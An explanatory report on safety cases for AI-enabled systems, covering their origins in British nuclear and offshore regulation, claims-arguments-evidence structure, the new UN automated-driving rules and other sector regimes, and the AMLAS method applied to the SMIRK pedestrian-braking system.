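# Safety cases and assurance evidence for AI-enabled systems under regulation

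## What is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. British law requires one, under various names, for nuclear sites, major chemical plants and offshore oil platforms, and engineers also write them for aircraft, cars and healthcare. Each case covers only the use and setting it describes, so a case for a warehouse robot that works behind a fence does not show that the robot is safe on an open floor.

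A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Engineers use the term "assurance case" for the same kind of argument about any property, including security, where it is called a security case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system, service or organisation will operate as intended in a defined environment.

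Developers of driverless vehicles, medical devices and aircraft equipment now have to make safety cases for products with a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. An AI-enabled system is a product or service with at least one such component. The method is decades older than these products. It developed around reactors and oil platforms, and it still relies on several assumptions that were more or less true of them.

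### Origins in the nuclear and offshore industries

A 1957 fire at a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Accounts differ on when safety cases began. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, whereas Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to 1965. Both may be right if engineers were writing such arguments before the law required them. Under a new Nuclear Installations Act passed in 1965, an operator needs a licence before it starts up a nuclear plant, and a standard licence condition requires it to produce and maintain an adequate safety case, according to the offshore-safety official Peter Wilkinson (2002)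 in *Safety Cases*.

The chemical industry came to the same idea in a different way. Two principles of British safety law date back to the 1972 report of an inquiry under Lord Robens: whoever creates a risk must control it, and regulations should set goals instead of prescribing solutions. Wilkinson illustrates the contrast with two old factory rules. A prescriptive rule from 1965 forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. A goal-setting rule from 1961 required secure fencing around every dangerous part of a machine and let the factory choose the fence. With a safety case, the company must also argue in writing that it has met the goal. The method is appealing for new technology largely because a regulator can hardly write detailed rules in advance.

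The idea then became law in response to disasters. In 1974 several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped from a plant at Flixborough after a botched modification, and the explosion killed 28 people. A chemical release at Seveso, in Italy, two years later led to a European directive. From 1984, British manufacturers with dangerous substances on site had to write a safety report on what could go wrong and what they were doing about it.

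Offshore oil operators did not have to submit safety cases until after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when an explosion and fire destroyed the North Sea platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, that regulation should oblige the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Regulations followed in 1992, and *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out their terms. The operator had to show that it had adequate health and safety management systems, and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risk to people from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation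 in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

In Britain, "acceptably safe" means that risks have been reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep reducing a risk, though not necessarily to zero, until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth. The greater the risk, the more money the company is expected to spend.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

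*Safety cases*, the 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives working definitions of the three parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion that the writer can show to be true with appropriate confidence, for example that nuclear fuel will remain an intact barrier to fission products in normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence consists of the facts that bear on the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it should include its assumptions and limitations.

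Top-level claims in a safety case are usually imprecise, and lower-level claims make them exact. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) gives the example of a claim that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in the current condition and run it for a stated number of years. "Safe" and "current condition" mean little until lower-level claims define them in terms an engineer can check.

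Many developers draw the structure as a diagram, in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the British consultancy Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) from the University of York in the 1990s. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lists sample entries that form a small three-level case when two invented sub-claims are added. The top-level claim is that System X is adequately safe during the shutdown phase of operation, and the argument for it is to consider the subsystems in turn. The two sub-claims are that the interlock (the device that blocks an unsafe action) prevents System X from restarting during shutdown, and that the hardware fails rarely enough. The evidence at the bottom level is the interlock design documentation and the hardware reliability analysis report.

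| Entry in the example | Name in CAE | Name in GSN |
|---|---|---|
| System X is adequately safe during the shutdown phase | Claim | Goal |
| Consider the safety of each subsystem | Argument | Strategy |
| The interlock prevents a restart during shutdown; the hardware fails rarely enough | Sub-claims | Sub-goals |
| Interlock design documentation; hardware reliability analysis report | Evidence | Solutions |
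| What "shutdown phase" covers | Added text inside the claim | Context |

The two notations therefore differ mostly in vocabulary and in GSN's separate element for context. There is disagreement, though, about whether the middle row of reasoning can be left out. Adelard treats the strategy in GSN, like the argument in CAE, as optional when the approach is straightforward. Feakins and colleagues are stricter, and object to a published template for advanced general-purpose AI models that puts evidence beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. Their objection seems right for that claim. Most engineers can see why a design document is relevant to an interlock. It is much less obvious why test results should rule out an attack that nobody has yet devised, and readers need to see the reasoning in order to dispute it.

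ONR's guide tells inspectors not to insist on any notation and to ask whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety. The 2022 guide warns that organisations found the exercise unproductive when they began with the software tools before their staff understood how a claim depends on its evidence.

### Developer, assessor and regulator

The organisation that creates the risk writes and owns the case. This is the licensee in nuclear licence conditions, the dutyholder in ONR's guidance and usually the operator in the offshore rules. For a driverless car or a medical device, it is usually the developer. The organisation works through the hazards, decides on controls, and turns the result into operating limits, maintenance schedules, training and emergency plans for its staff to follow. ONR expects the people who will use the case to help prepare it. It also expects the dutyholder to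 keep the case up to date as the plant changes and to review the whole case, normally at least once every ten years. The 2026 guide adds an expectation that a case should disclose any use of artificial intelligence in drafting its text, compiling its arguments or carrying out its safety analysis.

Wilkinson thinks writing a safety case does more good than the finished document. He gives the example of a 1970s oil platform with an extra pipeline added by the operator. While preparing the safety case, the operator's staff realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and the company spent some £6 million fixing this. Not every safety case is used to find problems like this. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR announced its new guide and said it wanted to help return safety cases to their original purpose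 as "practical, operational documents", rather than paperwork produced mainly for the regulator.

An independent assessor, who did not write the case, reviews it for problems the writers missed, such as unsupported claims, tests that do not match the real system, and unstated assumptions. The assessor may come from a separate part of the developer's organisation or from an outside body. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that government assurance bodies or accredited third parties should do this for AI, checking that a case is complete and consistent, that its evidence is authentic, and that the controls it describes keep working. An assessor can return the case to its writers for more work but does not take it over, because the organisation that runs the system remains responsible for safety.

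The regulator decides whether the system may operate, but does not redo the operator's analysis. In Wilkinson's account, it judges whether the analysis of the risks is reasonable and whether the controls are capable of working, then checks on site that people apply them. The site visits matter because the quality of a safety case often doesn't match the quality of the installation. Wilkinson mentions well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases made them look better than they were. Under the British regimes he describes, once a case is accepted, it is an offence to run the installation in any way other than the case describes, so the operator has in effect written its own detailed rules. Anyone who wants to change an accepted system often has to start from this legal restriction.

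In practice the regulator may do the assessor's work too. ONR's guide counts regulatory assessment as one form that independent review can take.

### What a learned component changes

The classical method assumes that somebody has written down what the system should do, that the design stays stable after assessment, and that engineers know how it can fail. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments, find these assumptions behind practice in aerospace, rail and nuclear power. Designers there work to precise specifications. They look for hazards with methods such as fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each part could fail and what would follow. Once the system has met its fixed requirements, the justification mostly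 stands until the next design change. In its 2022 guide, ONR likewise expected a nuclear developer normally to have "frozen" the design before construction, and to put any later change through a formal process.

These assumptions were never perfectly true. Reactor graphite ages, operators improvise, and Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human behaviour and gradual drift in how people run a plant. But systems with learned components depart from the assumptions much further.

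The first difficulty is with the written specification. The developer of a camera system that has to recognise pedestrians can write that requirement down, but nobody writes the rules by which the system tells a pedestrian from a lamp post. The system learns those rules from training data, so an assessor cannot trace the requirement to a line of code that fulfils it. Lee and colleagues make this point chiefly about generative models, whose training objective may be as remote from their final use as predicting the next word of a text. A pedestrian detector has a narrower job and a fixed set of outputs, so more of the old approach still works, and engineers can specify everything around the detector, including the brakes, in the ordinary way.

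Developers also find out later how the system fails. Failure analysis requires understanding what each part does and why, and developers can't get that understanding by looking inside a large neural network. They have to test it after training to learn what it does. Some failures appear only under conditions close to real use, such as when a user hides an instruction in a text and the model follows it. A fault tree can still contain a box marked "detector misses pedestrian", but the developer has to determine its causes and likelihood by experiment, and can never be sure of having tested the conditions that matter.

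The design may not stay stable, because retraining a component on new data can change its behaviour in places the developer didn't mean to touch. Behaviour can also change when a product relies on a model that a supplier updates without notice. Lee and colleagues contrast this with aircraft software, which developers freeze after certification. The contrast is slightly overstated, since a developer that holds its own copy of a trained model can freeze that too, although it then can't correct the model quickly when new failures come to light.

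Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments for AI are moving from how a system was designed to how it behaves. Feakins and colleagues, writing about general-purpose AI models, think this can go too far. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. They want AI developers to make a similar case, starting with the first design decisions and continuing until the system goes out of service. The two positions are closer than they sound. An assessor can examine many of a developer's decisions, such as which data to collect, what limits to put around the model and when a human takes over. But those decisions do not settle how the learned component will behave, so the argument has to rely more on test results than it did for a valve or a relay.

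That leaves three practical questions for anyone who builds or judges such a case. What counts as evidence about a component whose developers learn how it behaves by testing it? Which rules must stay fixed as the system changes from version to version? How does the work of keeping the case valid grow as releases become more frequent?

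## What must developers show before approval?

Before allowing an AI-enabled system into use, a regulator can ask the developer for an argument in the form of a safety case and let the developer choose how to make it. Alternatively, the regulator can set objectives and ask for evidence on each, or audit the developer's safety management system, the organisation-wide processes the company uses to find, control and review risk.

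In a safety case for the pedestrian detector, the developer decides how to show that a missed pedestrian is unlikely to lead to an injury, perhaps by combining test results with a limit on the vehicle's speed, and the assessor judges whether the reasoning holds. With a list of requirements, somebody else has already decided what the developer must show, such as that the training data include night and rain and that the test images are not among the training images. Someone auditing the management system might never look at the camera, but would ask who in the company would notice a run of missed pedestrians and whether that person has the power to stop a release.

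A list of requirements depends on how well its writers knew the technology, and several existing lists predate learned components. A developer that can choose its own safety argument may pick one that suits the evidence it already has. A company with excellent procedures can still build a bad product. Most regimes therefore combine at least two of these demands, and the new international rules for driverless vehicles use all three.

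### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, both on automated driving systems. They cover vehicles that can do all the driving within a defined operating domain, including cars that drive themselves on the motorway and then hand control back to a person, and driverless taxis.

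Regulation 185 and GTR 26 have largely the same technical content, but they come under different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Covington, explains how this affects their legal force. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among the EU, Japan, South Korea and others, under which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

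Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an estimate of roughly one month, but the treaty's procedure does not allow the regulation to take effect that soon.

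Unlike a typical vehicle standard, these rules mostly don't set a test and a pass mark. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. His remarks are in the session reports attached to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle papers. The performance requirements are correspondingly general. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, quotes one of them: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft set no numerical performance thresholds and required no particular technology.

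The manufacturer has to turn these general requirements into something an assessor can check, and it does so in the safety case. The case has to establish that the system is free from unreasonable risk. By Sidley's account, it must show that the manufacturer has defined its safety objectives, has identified the hazards and reduced them, and has validated the system well enough for its intended use. The manufacturer must also describe the operating domain in detail:

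- geographic limits;
- types of road, their condition and their speed limits;
- weather and lighting;
- other road users and the traffic around the vehicle.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer's safety case must also describe how each automated feature responds to failures, whether through fallback operation, redundancy, a diversity of systems or the removal of automated driving functions. For a pedestrian detector, that might mean using a radar that works independently of the camera, or having the vehicle pull over when the camera fails.

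An operating domain is hard to describe because two cities can have the same kinds of road and the same weather, but drivers who behave quite differently at junctions. In an April 2026 proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, pointed out that the definition of the operating domain leaves out traffic behaviour. It wanted the guidance on safety cases to mention behaviour separately. The omission matters more for a learned component than for a brake, because a system that has learned to predict drivers in one city may predict them badly in another.

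The audit of the management system is a separate requirement. It covers the company over the whole life of the vehicle, from development to operation on the road, and Sidley notes that the draft requires periodic independent audits, internal and external. According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the company's safety policy should set out principles and objectives, recognise the risks of automated driving, and describe who is responsible for safety. It should also contain evidence of commitment and explain how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety. An assessor can check most of these from documents, which is a reason not to rely on the audit alone.

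The rules also require credible tests, so manufacturers must justify their test methods as well as report the results. Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation needs the most justification, because a simulated pedestrian who is easier to see than a real one will make a detector look better than it is. A paragraph added to the GTR in June 2026 requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. Authorities can evaluate the test environments, ask for demonstrations and require further tests, so passing a fixed set of tests is not enough for approval.

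### How safe is a competent and careful driver?

The system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but the rules leave the manufacturer to decide how to measure this. Under the proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the human driver is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, taking national differences into account. They may compare the system with a reference driver, argue from the behaviour they expect of a good driver, or do both, with neither approach presumed better.

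Guidance in UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, models a human reference driver who begins to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger and brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. Engineers can simulate another car cutting in and check whether this driver would have avoided the crash. If so, the automated system should avoid it too. The comparison is exact, but it covers only situations that someone has modelled.

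When the US government asked for comments on the draft GTR, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) accepted the human driver as a general concept but said that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria that a manufacturer can certify against and a regulator can check. This criticism is fair, because two manufacturers could choose different comparisons, one much easier to beat, and both claim equivalence. A single number would not fully solve the problem, because serious crashes are so rare per mile that a manufacturer could hardly show before launch that it had met the number. A regulator could still publish a few comparisons that every safety case must include and leave the rest to the manufacturer.

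The official guidance document for the two regulations may clarify some of this. The version of 13 November 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026), covers the structure of the safety case, the evidence manufacturers should provide and the audit of their management systems. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It will not give manufacturers a standard safety case to copy. An earlier proposal for its introduction, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the document's examples as neither definitive nor compulsory and calls for assessors to judge each case on its own merits.

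The rules do not yet have separate requirements for vehicles in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Japan raised these "end-to-end" systems with the drafting group in October 2026, according to working papers on GlobalAutoRegs. It noted advantages, including less dependence on detailed maps, but also that the model's decision-making is largely opaque and that it is hard to reproduce a failure or trace its cause after an accident. Japan suggested that the group identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, before amending the text. A manufacturer can still write a safety case for such a vehicle, but it cannot argue separately for the safety of perception and decision-making, so more of the case will rest on tests of the whole vehicle.

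### National rules for driverless vehicles

Great Britain had been moving towards safety cases for some time. A study for the Department for Transport, HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), advised against prescriptive approval of automated vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and the industry had no standard method of assuring safety. It proposed that developers submit a safety case report to the regulator. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists the evidence such a report would contain: a definition of the vehicles and their operation, a safety analysis, test results, and proof of an adequate safety management system. The developer would also have to explain why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support its claims.

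Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers may authorise a vehicle if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, and a company must take legal responsibility for how it drives. That company must be of good repute, in good financial standing and capable of doing the job. In judging safety, ministers must consider a Statement of Safety Principles, which is still a draft. The Act requires them to frame the principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that roads become safer overall. The second aim is harder to meet than the first if automated vehicles lead people to travel more, because the extra miles add crashes even if each vehicle is as safe as a human driver.

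Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to be central to the technical requirements for British approval, with authorisation and operator licensing on top. Much of this awaited secondary legislation when he wrote in July 2026. The government has been aiming to put the full regime into effect in the second half of 2027.

The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026. These rules are somewhat more specific than the UN text. According to its recitals, the regulation sets parameters for the traffic scenarios a manufacturer must consider and criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and simulation results. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon after adoption.

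China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the Chinese national regulation builds on the draft GTR but has additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, came out on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

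In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later investigate defects and order recalls. The law requires those standards to be specific and objective. Sidley points out that a safety case designed by each manufacturer does not easily fit that requirement, and thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations.

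Several American proposals would bring in safety cases by other means. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case and management system. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft GTR, including its requirement for a valid safety case. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require manufacturers to have a safety case and would extend NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. The bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on safety cases, but it is still accepting comments on which topics to cover, until 31 July 2027.

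Consumer Reports worries that if nobody outside the company reviews a safety case, manufacturers in the United States alone will decide whether their vehicles are safe enough for public roads. The group wants either NHTSA or independent experts to assess the claims, and it does not want a safety case to exempt a vehicle from the ordinary standards. Britain's offshore rules are a precedent for outside review, since each operator's case needed HSE's acceptance.

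### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the provider of a "high-risk" AI system a list of duties to meet before sale, but does not require a safety case. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training and test data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs. The system must come with instructions, allow human oversight, and be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The provider must also run a quality management system, so the Act combines a list with a management-system requirement.

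High-risk systems include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider checks its own compliance for most of the listed uses. Where product law already requires an outside body to assess a device, that body also checks the AI requirements.

As passed, the Act would have applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Developers can learn very little from a legal duty to be "appropriately" accurate until a standard or an assessor defines what is appropriate for a given product.

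Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. The EU regulates them under separate laws, and the Act requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. If manufacturers of driverless cars have to meet these requirements, they will therefore do so through vehicle approval.

### Aviation

Aviation has the most developed lists of objectives, partly because nobody can test software to the level of safety that regulators demand. On a large airliner, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion per flight hour, and no test programme runs for a billion hours. Regulators therefore look at how carefully the developer built and checked the software, and ask for more care where a failure would be worse. The usual standard, DO-178C,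 has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have minor effects.

These objectives assume that a developer writes requirements and then writes code to fulfil them. At the strictest level, tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome. This is a thorough check of conventional code. A neural network, however, can run on a short program that repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a handful of tests might cover all of it. The network's behaviour depends almost entirely on its numerical weights, which code coverage does not measure. A developer could therefore meet the objective in full and learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises a runway.

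The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with new objectives called "learning assurance". In its March 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the operating domain, show that the data represent it, control the training process, and verify that the trained model performs well on data not used in training. Other objectives cover explaining the system's outputs to users and reducing any remaining risk. The guidance applies to systems that assist people or work in a team with them; EASA has left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed adding these ideas to its rulebook, partly to bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation.

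The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have drafted a joint standard for machine learning in aeronautical products, ARP6983/ED-324. It would give manufacturers an agreed way to meet such objectives, much as DO-178C does for ordinary software. Aviation therefore still assesses systems against a list of objectives, but has rewritten the list for machine learning. This gives assessors something definite to check, although the approach depends on the objectives reflecting how a learned component actually behaves.

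### Medical devices and health IT

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for a premarket submission, and what the maker has to prove depends on the route. Many AI-enabled devices reach the market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Because the new device is judged against the older one, the older device's quality matters a great deal. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take a separate route, and the highest-risk devices need evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

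In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that the maker of an AI-enabled device explain in its submission the model and how people will use it, say where the training and test data came from, and keep the two sets separate. The maker should also report performance for relevant groups of patients as well as overall, since a good average can hide poor results for, say, people with darker skin. The agency also requires a quality management system, and its rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. It rarely asks for a safety case, although it recommended one for infusion pumps in 2014 guidance, after years of problems with those devices. A maker can still use a safety case to organise the rest of its evidence.

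England's health service requires safety cases for health IT, including software that is not a medical device. The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that puts the product into use. Each organisation must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report, and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer to approve the report. For example, a company that sells software for drafting consultation notes would have to consider what happens if the software leaves out an allergy. The hospital would have to consider whether its doctors will have time to check the notes.

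The second report allows for the fact that the same product can be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another. But the product can go into use without an outside regulator accepting either report. Much depends on the clinical safety officer, who works for the organisation that wants to sell or use the product.

### Nuclear and defence

A British nuclear operator that wants to use a learned component has to justify it in the site's safety case, as it would any other equipment. There is no separate approval for AI. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's existing principles for computer-based safety systems, the operator needs both evidence that the developer followed good standards and practices throughout and independent checks on the finished system. The first is hard to provide for a learned component while few suitable standards exist, so more of the justification has to come from the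 independent checks. An operator may find it easier to put a conventional safety system around the component and make only limited safety claims about the component itself.

The Ministry of Defence both buys military systems and bears the risk of using them. Its standard for contractors, Defence Standard 00-56, has long required safety cases for these systems. Its 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, adds AI-specific duties and requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The ministry has its own regulators, but they sit within the department, so they are independent in a different sense from ONR.

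Approval criteria differ between sectors as much as the required documents do. Under British nuclear law, the test is whether the operator could reasonably do more to reduce risk. The UN vehicle rules use a human driver as the benchmark, and the FDA often uses an older product. A test result that satisfies one regulator may therefore not address another's main criterion.

| Sector | Document required | Who judges it | Acceptance criterion |
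|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles, UN Regulation 185 (from early 2027 unless blocked) | Safety case, plus evidence of a safety management system | Vehicle approval authority or the technical service it appoints | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
| Driverless vehicles, Great Britain (regime not yet complete) | Application for authorisation; details await secondary legislation | Secretary of State for Transport | Drives safely and legally, in light of the Statement of Safety Principles |
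| Driverless vehicles, United States | Manufacturer's own certification; no federal duty to write a safety case | Manufacturer; NHTSA can investigate after sale | Meets federal standards; no unreasonable risk |
| High-risk AI, EU | Technical documentation, plus risk and quality management systems | Provider, or an outside body for some products | Meets the AI Act's listed requirements |
| Aircraft, EU | Evidence against certification objectives | EASA | The worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it must be |
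| Medical devices, United States | Premarket submission | FDA | Substantial equivalence, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Nuclear sites, Britain | Safety case | ONR, after the operator's own independent review | Risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Defence, Britain | Safety case | Ministry of Defence | Risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable |
| Health IT, England | Hazard log and clinical safety case report, from both manufacturer and user organisation | Each organisation's clinical safety officer | Clinical risk acceptable for the intended use |

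## What counts as evidence for a learned component?

A test score becomes evidence in a safety case only when the developer can trace it to a hazard. Suppose a camera system detects the pedestrian in 96% of test images. Whether that is good enough for emergency braking depends on how far away the missed pedestrians were, whether the system detected them a tenth of a second later, and whether the driver could still have stopped the car.

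AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, gives developers a way to do this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the developer fills in a standard piece of argument, and together the pieces form a safety case for the component. After a bad result, the developer may have to return to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more data. The method is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before release. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and focuses mainly on traditional components such as image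 classifiers rather than language models.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and publishes the safety case with the code and data. SMIRK is an early demonstration that runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against putting it in a real car. But the published figures are detailed enough for an outsider to trace each hazard to the test results and check the conclusion.

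### From a hazard to a number

AMLAS begins with the whole vehicle, because a detector can cause harm only when something acts on its output. Before applying AMLAS, the developer needs a list of hazards and a decision on how much risk is acceptable. At a workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK: it could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). Either may be fatal, but the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian and can do almost nothing about ghost braking. One system requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

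The developer then works out how much of this requirement falls on the learned component, which depends on the rest of the system. Hawkins and colleagues accept a smaller share where a conventional part provides a backup, or where a person checks the output and the developer allows for people's tendency to trust automation too much. In SMIRK, a radar finds objects ahead and software calculates the time to collision, so the camera component only has to decide whether an object is a pedestrian when a collision is less than four seconds away.

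At the second stage, the developer turns this into something measurable. An object-detection network draws boxes on an image, so "identify a pedestrian" has to become a statement about boxes. SMIRK's developers count a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half the area they cover together. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS requirements as always based on performance and robustness. Performance is how often the component is right, and robustness is whether it stays right when the pedestrian's size, pose or clothing changes.

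One of SMIRK's performance requirements is 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres. The component can miss some images and still detect a pedestrian in time, because the camera takes ten images a second, which gives it about 40 chances in the four seconds before a collision. If misses were independent, a component that missed 7% of images would miss five in a row less than twice in a million attempts. In practice misses come in runs, because a pedestrian who is hard to recognise in one image looks much the same in the next. SMIRK's requirements therefore also state that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the component may miss the pedestrian at most once.

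The choice of 93% is the weakest step in getting from the hazard to the requirement. Borg and colleagues took the figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked in their simulator, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. A maker of real cars would have to try to do that by estimating how often pedestrians step into the road, how often drivers fail to react, and how fast the car would then hit the pedestrian.

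### Data, training and verification

Nobody writes down the rules a detector follows, so Paterson and colleagues treat its data as a way of encoding the specification. The data therefore need their own requirements. SMIRK's data must be relevant to the operating domain, cover it completely, be balanced between groups such as men and women, and have accurate labels. For example, a box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

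SMIRK's operating domain is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. To cover this domain, the team simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, varying speed, direction and distance. They added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to test whether the system would brake for objects that are not people.

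AMLAS requires three separate data sets. Developers train the model on the first and test it on the second during development. They leave the third untouched until the model is ready for release, because repeatedly adjusting a model against the same test images fits the model to those images. The SMIRK team also used different human figures in each set. The training data showed two men and a woman, while a child and a construction worker appeared only in the final verification. Engineers who had not helped develop the model led that verification.

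Some training decisions are safety decisions. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and SMIRK discards anything below 0.448. The team chose this threshold to keep false detections on part of the development data within the limit. A higher threshold would reduce ghost braking but miss more pedestrians. An assessor who sees only the final test scores would not know about this trade-off, which is one reason AMLAS requires a log of the model's development.

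The final system also has a runtime check, which rejects images that look unlike the training data. Borg and colleagues report results on the verification data with and without it:

| Requirement | Detector alone | With runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrian in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
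| False detection in at most 0.1% of images, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(Images with no pedestrian count towards the total in the first row, so even a perfect detector would score only about 96%.)

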